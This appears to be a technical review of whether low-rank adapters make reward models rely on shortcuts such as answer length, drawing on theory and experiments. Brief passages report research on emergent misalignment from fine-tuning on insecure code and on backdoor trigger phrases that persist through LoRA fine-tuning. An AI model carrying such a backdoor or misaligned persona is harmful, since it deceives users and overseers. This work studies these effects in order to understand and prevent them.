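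Below this threshold, Zeng and Lee bound the average error by a sum over the target layers. Each term is the layer's first discarded singular value multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the other layers' weights, because later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones. In tests with networks of width 16, the error was close to zero at the predicted rank of 8, and networks first trained on related data needed a lower rank. In the ReLU networks, ordinary gradient training beat the constructed adapters at small ranks, so the threshold for these networks is sufficient for an exact match but not always necessary.

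For transformers, Zeng and Lee consider a target model of the same size and depth as the frozen model. They define a rank gap for each block and for the output layer, and show that an adapter rank of half the largest gap is enough to match the target. Half is enough because attention depends on products of two matrices, such as the query and key matrices, and each can supply part of the change. In the worst case, the required rank is half the model's width, or 2,048 for a width of 4,096. The adapters go mainly on the attention matrices, and the feedforward biases must also be trainable.

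Reward model adapters usually have much lower rank, often between 8 and 64, and the transformer theorem gives no error estimate below its threshold. It also omits skip connections, which real backbones use to add each layer's input to its output. But the theorem requires identical outputs on every possible input, whereas a reward model only has to rank realistic answers correctly. The theorem therefore neither confirms nor refutes the capacity claim at rank 16.

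Zeng and Lee show that fully training every layer of a random ReLU network except the first cannot make it match even a one-layer target, whereas low-rank changes to all the layers can. Freezing early layers may therefore do more harm than restricting the rank of the updates in every layer, although the first layer of a pretrained backbone is far more useful than a random one.

### What "exists" leaves out

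These theorems all show that suitable adapters exist. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave out whether training finds these adapters and whether the resulting model works on new data. They compute their adapters from the weights of a target model, which a developer doesn't have. The developer has to train on preference labels instead, so gradient descent could end at a different adapter that fits the same labels by relying on response length.

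Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) get closer to training by studying the loss itself in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*. They add a penalty on the sum of the singular values of ΔW, which at the optimum is equivalent to weight decay on A and B. For a single adapted matrix, they prove that some solution with the lowest possible penalised loss has rank r, where r(r + 1)/2 ≤ d and d is the number of independent quantities through which ΔW can affect the loss.

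For a 4096 × 4096 matrix in the middle of a network, d can be as high as 4096². The formula then gives a rank bound of 5,792, which is no restriction because the matrix's rank cannot exceed 4,096. The result is much stronger for the last matrix. With a fixed head, ΔW affects the loss only through wᵀΔW, so a lemma of Nguyen-Chi and colleagues implies that a rank-one optimum exists. This agrees with the algebra above and adds that a rank-one update is optimal even with the penalty.

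Their survey of earlier work includes a bound by Jang and colleagues that depends on the number of examples instead. If fine-tuning changes the network so little that a linear approximation is accurate, there is a solution with rank no higher than roughly the square root of twice the number of outputs to fit. For 137,000 preference pairs, with one score difference to fit per pair, that rank is at most 522. The survey also describes a proof by Kim and colleagues that, under certain conditions, LoRA training ends either at a low-rank solution with the lowest possible loss or at a qualitatively different solution of higher rank. Even if training were guaranteed to reach the lowest loss, we still wouldn't know which features the model uses.

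### How many labels an adapter can store

An adapter could also fail because it is too small to store the information in its training data. Preference labels contain little information. Each one records only which of two answers won, so it carries at most one bit. The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same figure, since a model that gives both answers an equal chance of winning has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which equals one bit. Once the model can predict some of the labels, each new label adds less information on average.

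Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a rank-32 adapter with 22.5 million weights on subsets of a collection of 137,000 preference pairs. The labels contain at most 137,000 bits, one per pair. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that neural networks can store two bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could store 45 million bits, about 330 times as many as it would need to memorise every label. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrices would have about 700,000 weights and could still store about ten times as many bits as the labels contain.

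The two-bit figure is generous here. Thinking Machines took it from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained whole networks for a very long time on synthetic data with a known amount of information. An adapter trained briefly on real answers may store much less. But even at a hundredth of a bit per weight, the rank-32 adapter could store 225,000 bits, which would still be enough.

Training a chat model to write the same answers is far more demanding, because it has to predict every token, while a reward model reads the same text but has to predict only the label. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text typically contains about one bit of information per token. If the chosen answers averaged 200 tokens, 137,000 of them would total about 27 million tokens and contain about 27 million bits. Its *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter weights as answer tokens for this kind of training, so the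 22.5-million-weight adapter would be slightly too small by that rule.

An adapter can have enough capacity to store the labels and still be unable to judge answers well. If coin tosses had decided all 137,000 labels, they would still hold 137,000 bits, and an adapter could memorise them by using some odd phrase in each pair, without learning anything about new answers. Conversely, the rule "prefer the proof with no invalid step" takes few bits to write down, but following it requires a network that can check proofs. The bit count therefore rules out a shortage of storage as the reason a reward model relies on length, but the adapted backbone may still be unable to carry out the necessary checks.

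### What happens when the rank is varied

Thinking Machines tested how capacity affects learning by training Llama and Qwen models with low-rank updates of ranks 1 to 512 and comparing them with full fine-tuning. For supervised training, the team made one pass through Tulu3, a collection of instructions and answers, and a subset of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. They tried several learning rates in each condition and measured how well the models predicted the text.

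High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed those curves at first, then learned more slowly, though they kept improving. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. Thinking Machines interprets its start as the point where an adapter runs out of capacity. For unexplained reasons, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other in a one-billion-parameter model.

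In reinforcement learning, by contrast, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning when the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, training progressed almost identically at different ranks, both on the training problems and on harder competition problems. Both the adapters and full fine-tuning led the model to check its work and abandon failed approaches.

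Thinking Machines had expected this from comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the number of weights in the adapter. Each attempt at a problem earns one reward, which provides roughly one bit. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has three million weights. Preference training also provides little information per example, since one label covers a whole pair of answers, and in this respect it is closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised training on text. Low-rank reward models can therefore probably fit their labels about as well as fully fine-tuned ones. However, the experiments included no reward models.

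### Reasoning gains from very few trained weights

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter. It builds each matrix's weight change from fixed random combinations of the frozen matrix's two strongest singular directions, so the change has a rank of at most two. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that set how much of each combination to add, and many matrices can share the same list.

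Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters in total, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb even the irrelevant details of the example text, while a reward is a more direct signal of what matters.

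The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the model received about 90,000 rewards. The adapter could have memorised at most a tiny fraction of them. It must have learned some simple adjustment that helps on most problems, which is possible only if the backbone already has the required skills.

Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The model may already have the knowledge, so that fine-tuning only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. In another of their experiments, which supports this, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raised its score only to 91.8%. The gain across six mathematics benchmarks was larger, from an average of 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2%.

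A tiny weight change can make a model much more accurate, so low rank does not confine training to superficial effects. But if the change works mainly by altering style, this result also shows how little capacity a stylistic change needs. The effect depends on the backbone too. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's training data may have included similar problems, and Morris and colleagues tested the models only on mathematics.

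Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found a limit that Thinking Machines did not. They used reinforcement learning on about 17,400 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. These are its average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
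| None | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |

The rank-1 adapter brought no improvement on average. Yin and colleagues conclude that learning to reason requires more capacity than rank 1 provides. But rank 16 did better than rank 32, so capacity does not explain all the differences. Several of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. The experiment also used the same learning rate for every rank and for full fine-tuning, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

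A related method called DoRA scored 46.6%, higher than full fine-tuning, with the same nominal rank of 32. DoRA also learns to rescale parts of the original matrix, so its total weight change can have a much higher rank. Its higher score might mean that a higher rank helps, or that its form of update is easier to train.

The two studies' results may also differ because their models had different things left to learn. Morris and colleagues began with a general chat model that could gain from longer solutions. Yin and colleagues used a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so further gains may have required changes that were harder to express with a low-rank update. This would fit Zeng and Lee's result that the required rank depends on the distance between the frozen model and the target. For a reward model, that distance would be smaller if the backbone can already distinguish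 good answers from bad ones.

### When extra rank adds error

Raising an adapter's rank r can increase error, because an adapter with more freedom can also fit more noise. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) estimates this effect for a d × d matrix and n training examples, assuming that the ideal weight change has a known rank and that the loss is roughly quadratic around it. The expected error above the best possible loss has two parts. One is half the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The other comes from estimating the adapter from limited data and grows in proportion to rd/n.

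The following values are for d = 512, n = 10,000 and an ideal change with eight singular values of 1. They leave out constant factors in the noise term.

| Rank | Error from discarded terms | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Rank 8 is best. Rank 64 is about as bad as rank 2, but for a different reason.

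The cost of extra rank applies only to fitting without regularisation. Arunan J also proves that a suitable penalty on the singular values removes it, and in a simulation with a true rank of 4, the penalised error stayed at 0.265 for every rank from 4 to 32, while the unpenalised error rose from 0.334 to 1.831. (Another theorem in the paper claims that no method can avoid the cost, which contradicts this result as stated.)

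Tests on small text classifiers gave weaker support. With 500 training examples, RoBERTa's loss on a sentiment task was 0.440 at rank 1, 0.271 at rank 32 and 0.642 at rank 128, where accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. DistilBERT, a smaller model, had almost the same loss on this task at every rank from 1 to 64 and did clearly worse only at rank 128. Arunan J set α equal to r, which removes the usual division by the rank, and kept the learning rate fixed. Training may therefore have taken larger steps at higher ranks, and RoBERTa's drop in accuracy at rank 128 could come from failed optimisation instead of the predicted noise.

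If the prediction carries over to reward models, a low rank could help when annotators often disagree or make careless choices, because the adapter would have less capacity to fit their mistakes. It would not protect against a preference for length, because that preference is consistent across pairs, unlike random mistakes.

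## Does training favour the simplest signal in the data?

The second version of the claim is that a reward model learns shallow features first, and training may end before it learns substantive ones. Researchers call the tendency to learn easy predictive features first "simplicity bias". It also occurs when all weights are trained, so it counts against LoRA only if adapters make it stronger.

### How a shallow feature gets ahead

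Suppose a reward model can detect only an answer's substance and length. Its score is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at zero. In every pair, the chosen answer has 1 unit more substance than the rejected one. The two answers also differ in length by 2 units, and the chosen one is longer in 70% of pairs.

At the start the model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so all pairs influence the first step equally. That step raises each weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. For substance the average is 1, and for length it is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. If the weights become 0.1 and 0.08, substance adds 0.1 to the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one, while length adds or subtracts 0.08 × 2 = 0.16. When the chosen answer is shorter, the model therefore prefers the rejected answer by 0.06, even though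 substance predicts every label and length predicts only 70% of them.

Further training corrects this. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the largest gradients, and in all of them the better answer is shorter. Their gradients limit the weight on length while the weight on substance keeps growing. With noisy labels and a single pass through the data, training might end before this correction happens.

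*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks in which all the weights are trained. Early in training, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows in proportion to β²(2q − 1), where β is its strength and q is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. In the example, length has β = 2 and q = 0.7, which gives 1.6, compared with 1 for substance. Strength is squared because a stronger feature gets a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature's larger value.

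*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes tests of a linear model with the same two-feature structure. What the model learned changed when the shortcut's β(2q − 1) exceeded the strength of the genuine feature, which is a stricter threshold. Above it, the shortcut also gets the larger weight. The example is just below this threshold, since its β(2q − 1) is 0.8 and the genuine feature's strength is 1.

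Training can also favour a feature because it is less noisy. Yang and colleagues show that slightly later in training, the genuine feature's contribution is at most about √2 times the shortcut's noise level divided by the genuine feature's, with each level measured relative to the feature's size. If length were a tenth as noisy as correctness, correctness would contribute at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. Length may well have such an advantage, since Fein and colleagues' linear classifiers separated long from concise answers almost perfectly. But the theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut are rare, so it does not cover a feature that fails in 30% of pairs.

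### Simplicity bias without a rank limit

A neural network can favour a simple feature so strongly that it ignores complex ones that are equally predictive. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature between examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the complex features had no effect. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

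*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models develop during training, describes a similar order of learning in language models. Early in training, their predictions mostly follow word frequency, and a part of the network that predicts each word from the one before it forms. *Position* adds that training may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent in natural data. Under either explanation, a reward model would tend to learn length early if longer answers win most pairs.

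Which feature a network learns first also depends on how strongly each feature appears in the data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the digit. They trained one network with ordinary gradient descent and another with Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of each update equal. When the pixel was faint, the gradient descent network relied on the digit's shape for longer than the Muon network did. With a brighter pixel, the gradient descent network learned to use the pixel first and did worse than the Muon network on images without the pixel. The choice of optimiser changed how much a network relied on a shortcut, even though neither network had a rank limit.

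Simplicity bias also depends on the network's design and the amount of data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace much of the bias to ReLU units, and they could steer networks toward different image features by replacing those units with learned functions. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the encoding of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. This favours a shortcut when there are few examples and a more complex feature as the number grows. They found the same progression in neural networks.

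A developer can therefore change the balance by changing the data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes briefly training a small language model to find the examples it already predicts well, then repeating the harder ones more often when training the main model. This lowered the main model's loss on new text.

### Could adapters widen the head start?

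LoRA might strengthen simplicity bias because an adapter's weight change is a product of two matrices, and training a product affects strong and weak signals differently from training a single matrix. Dragutinović and colleagues restate a classical result about two-layer linear networks, which are also products of two matrices. If both matrices start near zero, gradient descent learns the singular components of the target one at a time, strongest first. The time a component takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so a component with singular value 5 takes a fifth as long as one with singular value 1.

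In the same linear problem, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, training a single matrix directly would move every component toward its target at the same relative rate. If length were the strong component and correctness the weak one, training a product of two matrices would therefore give length a longer lead over correctness than training a single matrix would.

Real adapters only partly fit this description. In LoRA, B starts at zero, but A starts with random numbers that need not be small. According to *LoRA-GA²* (2026), early training then roughly projects the full gradient onto the few directions in A. Training does not favour a strong signal that lies mostly outside those directions. Full fine-tuning probably also learns some components one at a time, because a backbone passes its input through many matrices in turn.

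Some other restrictions on training increase reliance on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with a core feature that determines the label and a spurious feature that only correlates with it. With enough data and no restriction, the fitted model puts no weight on the spurious feature on average. With a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, the average weight on the spurious feature is no longer zero.

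For example, suppose both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength 0.5 on the squared weights, the best weights are 0.53 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious one. Without the penalty, they would be 1 and 0. The penalty spreads the weight across both features because two moderate weights add less to it than one large one. If the spurious feature's standard deviation doubled, its contribution (weight times standard deviation) would rise from 0.25 to 0.38.

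Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty that minimises error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. By analogy, a developer who tunes a reward model for accuracy on held-out pairs could increase its reliance on length without noticing. However, a ridge penalty limits the size of the weights, not the rank of their change.

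A different restriction had the opposite effect in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023). Trivedi and colleagues paired photographs with handwritten digits. The photograph determined the label, but the digit usually matched it during training. They then tested the models on new photographs with random digits, where relying on the digit leads to mistakes:

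| What training could change | Digit matched 95% of the time | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| All weights | 60% | 36% | 27% |
| Final layer first, then all weights | 84% | 78% | 75% |

The fully fine-tuned model relied on the digit far more than the model in which only the final layer was trained. Trivedi and colleagues explain that freezing the rest of the network preserved useful features from earlier training, while full fine-tuning led the model to use the digit instead. A restricted update could likewise protect a reward model against shortcuts if its backbone already encodes correctness well.

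The models were not equally accurate, though. After training at 95% correlation, the final-layer model got 92% of the new photographs right when the digits still matched the labels, compared with 98% for full fine-tuning. Trivedi and colleagues also did not test LoRA, whose adapters can change a model much more than a new final layer can.

### A shared factor adds up in one direction

The best formal reason to link shortcuts with rank comes from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), which examines where in the weight change a shortcut ends up. Suppose a collection of financial advice covers mortgages, pensions and taxes, but all of it has the same political slant. The slant pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the different topics push them in many directions. Training adds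 up these pushes, so the slant could dominate even if it is a small part of each example.

To make this precise, they treat the change in one weight matrix as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N training examples. They split each gradient into a part that teaches the shortcut and a part that teaches the task, then make three assumptions.

1. **The shortcut is coherent.** Its part of example i's gradient is αᵢuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors that are the same for all examples. Only the positive number αᵢ varies, and its average is ᾱ (unrelated to the adapter's scale α).
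2. **The task is complex.** The average task gradient, μ_T, spreads about evenly over r_T singular directions. If ‖μ_T‖ is its overall size, no single direction has a strength above ‖μ_T‖/√r_T. Individual examples differ from this average by random noise of typical size τ.
3. **The shortcut is surprising.** ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ_T‖ and τ/√N. The reasoning is that the backbone can already do the task to some extent but does not expect the shortcut to accompany it, so the shortcut produces larger gradients.

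Let u₁ and v₁ be the strongest singular directions of the weight change. Theorem 1 states that

|u₁ᵀu| · |v₁ᵀv| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

The left side measures how well the strongest directions match the shortcut's directions, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The last term comes from noise and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The proof bounds the largest singular value from below and above. Without noise, the shortcut contributes Nᾱ along u and v, and the task can add or subtract at most N‖μ_T‖/√r_T along any pair of directions. The largest singular value is therefore at least Nᾱ − N‖μ_T‖/√r_T. It is also at most Nᾱ times the match, plus N‖μ_T‖/√r_T. Combining these inequalities and dividing by Nᾱ gives the bound on the match.

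If ‖μ_T‖/ᾱ is 0.2 and the task spreads over 16 directions, the bound without noise is 1 − 2 × 0.2/4 = 0.9. With only four directions it is 1 − 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.8. Other values follow in the same way:

| Task directions r_T | ‖μ_T‖/ᾱ = 0.2 | ‖μ_T‖/ᾱ = 1 | ‖μ_T‖/ᾱ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | no information |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The match can never be below 0, so the theorem gives no information once ‖μ_T‖/ᾱ reaches half the square root of r_T. The bottom row also shows that a shortcut can dominate the strongest direction even when the task is twice as strong overall, as long as the task is varied enough.

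Length in preference data only partly fits these assumptions. If the chosen answer is longer in 70% of pairs, length has the opposite effect in the other 30%, so αᵢ is not always positive. The proof depends mainly on the average αᵢ, which falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of what it would be if the longer answer always won. This raises a ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the bound for 16 task directions from 0.9 to 0.75. We don't know the actual ratio for any preference dataset.

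### Testing the theorem on language models

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used this result to build a correction called GRASP. They first train a LoRA adapter normally, record the strongest singular directions of the change in each adapted matrix, and discard the adapter. They then train a new adapter, removing each gradient's component along those directions. If the shortcut lies along those directions, as the theorem implies, this should prevent the model from learning it while still letting the model learn most of the task.

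The first experiment fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Earlier work found that such training also makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, a result called emergent misalignment. The examples come from prompts that asked for deliberately hidden flaws, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard a malicious persona as the shared factor. In the earlier work, presenting the same code as educational removed the effect.

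The second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice. The third trained the same model on 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral, and measured whether it drifted to the right on other political topics.

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary LoRA | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
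|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% misaligned answers | 0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% misaligned answers | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance | 13.7-point drift | 6.1-point drift | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The task scores measure how often the model wrote vulnerable code, how closely it followed the style of the bad medical advice, and how substantive its financial advice was. Most of the 59.1% were incoherent answers. Without those, the figure was 4.0%, which GRASP also reduced to zero.

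Removing the strongest direction therefore reduced the unwanted behaviour much more than it reduced task performance, as the theorem predicts. The adapters also appeared to have the expected structure. In the medical and financial experiments, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 60% and 63% of the variance in the weight change, and was more than twice as strong as the next one.

The political result is the closest to a naturally occurring correlation and also the weakest, with almost half of the drift remaining. The original chat model scored 1.69 on financial content, so both kinds of training made its advice worse.

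### From the theorem to low rank

If the shortcut occupies the strongest direction, an adapter with very low rank might keep the shortcut and drop the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues do not make this inference, and their assumptions and proof do not involve the adapter's rank. They used rank 32 for the coding model and rank 16 for the chat model, and did not try other ranks or full fine-tuning.

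The gradient argument also applies to full fine-tuning, because the proof adds up gradients for the whole weight matrix. A coherent shortcut would dominate the strongest direction there too. Low rank could make a difference only by leaving fewer directions for other features.

The inference also assumes that a small adapter learns the strongest part of what full fine-tuning would have learned. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) partly support this in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*. They prove that, for linear models, LoRA's two matrices align with the singular directions of the first gradient of full fine-tuning. But their proof covers only adapters whose rank is at least that of the ideal weight change, so it does not show what an adapter drops when its rank is lower.

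Even at rank 1, adapters on different matrices can learn different parts of the task, and the 1.5-billion-weight model in the medical experiment had adapters on 196 matrices. The gradients also change during training. Once a reward model follows length, the pairs that length predicts correctly have little influence, and the remaining pairs push the adapter toward other features. The theorem doesn't account for this change because it adds up the gradients as if they came from a single step.

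In a related experiment, Alizadeh Vandchali, Liao and Kyrillidis (2025, *One Rank at a Time*) trained rank-one components in sequence, freezing each one and fitting the next to the remaining error. For linear regression, an exact solution at each step recovers the singular components of the output data from strongest to weakest. An inaccurate early component makes the later ones worse, because they are fit to the error it leaves.

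Alizadeh Vandchali and colleagues then trained small image classifiers on half the classes of three datasets and taught them the other half using three rank-one adapters, trained one after another. They got better results when they trained the first adapter more, and concluded that it captures most of the necessary adaptation. Here the first adapter learned much of the task itself, but the data had no deliberate shortcut, and ordinary LoRA trains all its components at once.

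### Removing the weakest directions instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where shortcuts sit. They fully fine-tuned three chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four classification tasks with known shortcuts:

- In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups often accompany toxic comments.
- In MNLI, sentences that share many words are more likely to be labelled as one implying the other.
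- In QQP, questions that share many words are more likely to be paraphrases.
- In FEVER, a claim that overlaps with the evidence is more likely to be true.

The researchers measured reliance on the shortcut as the gap in accuracy between examples where it works and examples where it fails. They then split each weight change into its singular components, kept only the strongest, and retested the model without further training.

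This reduced the gap for all 12 combinations of model and task and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MNLI to 68% for the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments, and 11 of the 12 were above 30%. The best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Sun and Troitskii chose the best setting they tested for each combination.

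Their abstract gives a reduction of "up to 5×" on CivilComments, which would be 80%. The largest reduction they report within the accuracy limit is 68% of the gap, a factor of about 3.1.

Sun and Troitskii suggest that broadly useful patterns end up in the strong components and less consistent regularities, such as shortcuts, in the weak ones. Two controls on CivilComments support this. When they kept the weakest components instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. But truncation also moves a model back toward its backbone, which has not learned the shortcut, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement.

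They also trained LoRA adapters on CivilComments at ranks 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. The gaps stayed close to that of the fully fine-tuned model, whereas they should have been smaller if a low-rank adapter were equivalent to a truncated full update. The smallest Qwen model did have a smaller gap at rank 16, but it was also less accurate, so it had probably learned less of everything. As the rank increased, accuracy approached that of full fine-tuning, and the gap grew to about the same size as with full fine-tuning or slightly larger. For all three models, truncating a full update gave a smaller gap than LoRA at matched accuracy.

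### Can both findings be right?

The two studies examined different kinds of shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume a factor that nearly all examples share and that produces larger gradients than the task. In Sun and Troitskii's four tasks, the shortcuts are weaker correlations with many exceptions, and the task is the more consistent signal. A strong shared factor could occupy the top direction while a weaker correlation occupies a lower one. Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, since brightening the pixel alone changed which feature gradient descent favoured.

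The truncation experiment also had another limit: it removed the top direction only in the controls. For a matrix with 1,000 singular values, keeping 5% leaves the 50 strongest directions, more than a rank-16 or rank-32 adapter has. So the results can't show whether one of those 50 directions carries a shortcut.

One of Sun and Troitskii's tests is harder to reconcile with the theorem. They added a fixed marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones, so the marker predicted the label perfectly. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, and its gap was 83 points. A shortcut this strong and uniform should lie in the top direction and survive truncation. Yet keeping only the strongest 5% of components raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to about 4 points, close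 to the backbone's performance.

Sun and Troitskii expected this, reasoning that truncation can only shrink an update that contains nothing but the shortcut. That doesn't explain why the strongest 5% of directions were not enough to preserve the shortcut. The marker's effect must have depended on many weaker directions, so a sum of gradients may be a poor description of full fine-tuning.

The shape of the weight changes supports the same conclusion. In the fully fine-tuned models, it took about three quarters of the singular components to reach 90% of the total squared strength, and the pattern was similar for the marker and the four natural tasks. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' adapters, a single direction accounted for about 60%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a rank-16 adapter has only 16 directions. The studies also used different data, so we can't tell how much of the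 difference comes from the training method.

Length in preference data looks more like Sun and Troitskii's correlations than like a malicious persona present in every example, since shorter answers win a substantial share of pairs. If their explanation applied to reward models, the strong components would encode correctness and the weak ones length, and low rank would do no harm. But their LoRA results show that we can't predict an adapter's behaviour by truncating a full update. This also undermines the step from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' theorem to low rank, because that step treats an adapter as a truncated full update.

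The LoRA models on CivilComments are therefore more informative than either theory about where shortcuts sit. When they were about as accurate as the fully fine-tuned model, they relied on the shortcut about as much, which is evidence against rank having a strong effect between 16 and 256. An adapter would be most likely to capture the shortcut but not the task at ranks of 1 to 4, and neither study trained adapters that small.

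## How do low-rank and fully fine-tuned models differ in behaviour?

In Sun and Troitskii's tests on CivilComments, adapters and full fine-tuning led to similar reliance on the shortcut. The two methods differ more in chat and coding models, though not always in the same direction. None of these experiments involved reward models, so they are only indirect evidence of how reward models would behave.

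### Learning less and forgetting less

Full fine-tuning often teaches a model more than a low-rank adapter does, but it also makes the model forget more of what it already knew. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They measured learning with short programming tasks (HumanEval) and mathematics problems (GSM8K), and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

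After four passes through a set of programming questions and answers, the model with a rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the programming tasks. The rank-64 model solved 41.7% and the rank-256 model solved 49.8%, about the same as the 49.7% that full fine-tuning reached after eight passes. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code instead, even the rank-256 model solved fewer tasks than the fully fine-tuned model, 22.4% compared with 26.3%. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters.

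After training on the programming questions, models averaged 41.4% on the other tests with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter. For mathematics, the difference almost disappeared at rank 256 (55.9% against 56.7%). On the programming tasks, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues later found that LoRA also forgot less in small classifiers that were equally accurate under both methods. These results suggest that LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less.

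How much worse an adapter performs than full fine-tuning depends on the task. On Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of instructions and conversations, even adapters of lower rank matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. Preference data also mostly cover ordinary chat, so we expect a low-rank reward model to be about as accurate as a fully fine-tuned one on most prompts, and perhaps less accurate on code.

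Forgetting less could help or hurt a reward model. An adapter should preserve more of the knowledge needed to judge correctness, but also more of the backbone's unwanted biases, such as the slight preference for answers from its own model family that Malik and colleagues found. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes a similar problem with backdoors, where an attacker has trained a model to respond to a trigger phrase in a chosen way. Later full fine-tuning on a clean task tends to overwrite the link between the trigger and the response, but LoRA often leaves it in place. According to the paper, low rank alone does not explain well when this happens.

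### Intruder dimensions

LoRA also leaves a recognisable mark on the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues found it by comparing the singular vectors of a whole weight matrix before and after training, where the studies of shortcuts looked only at the weight change. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the original matrix W and of the fine-tuned matrix W′.
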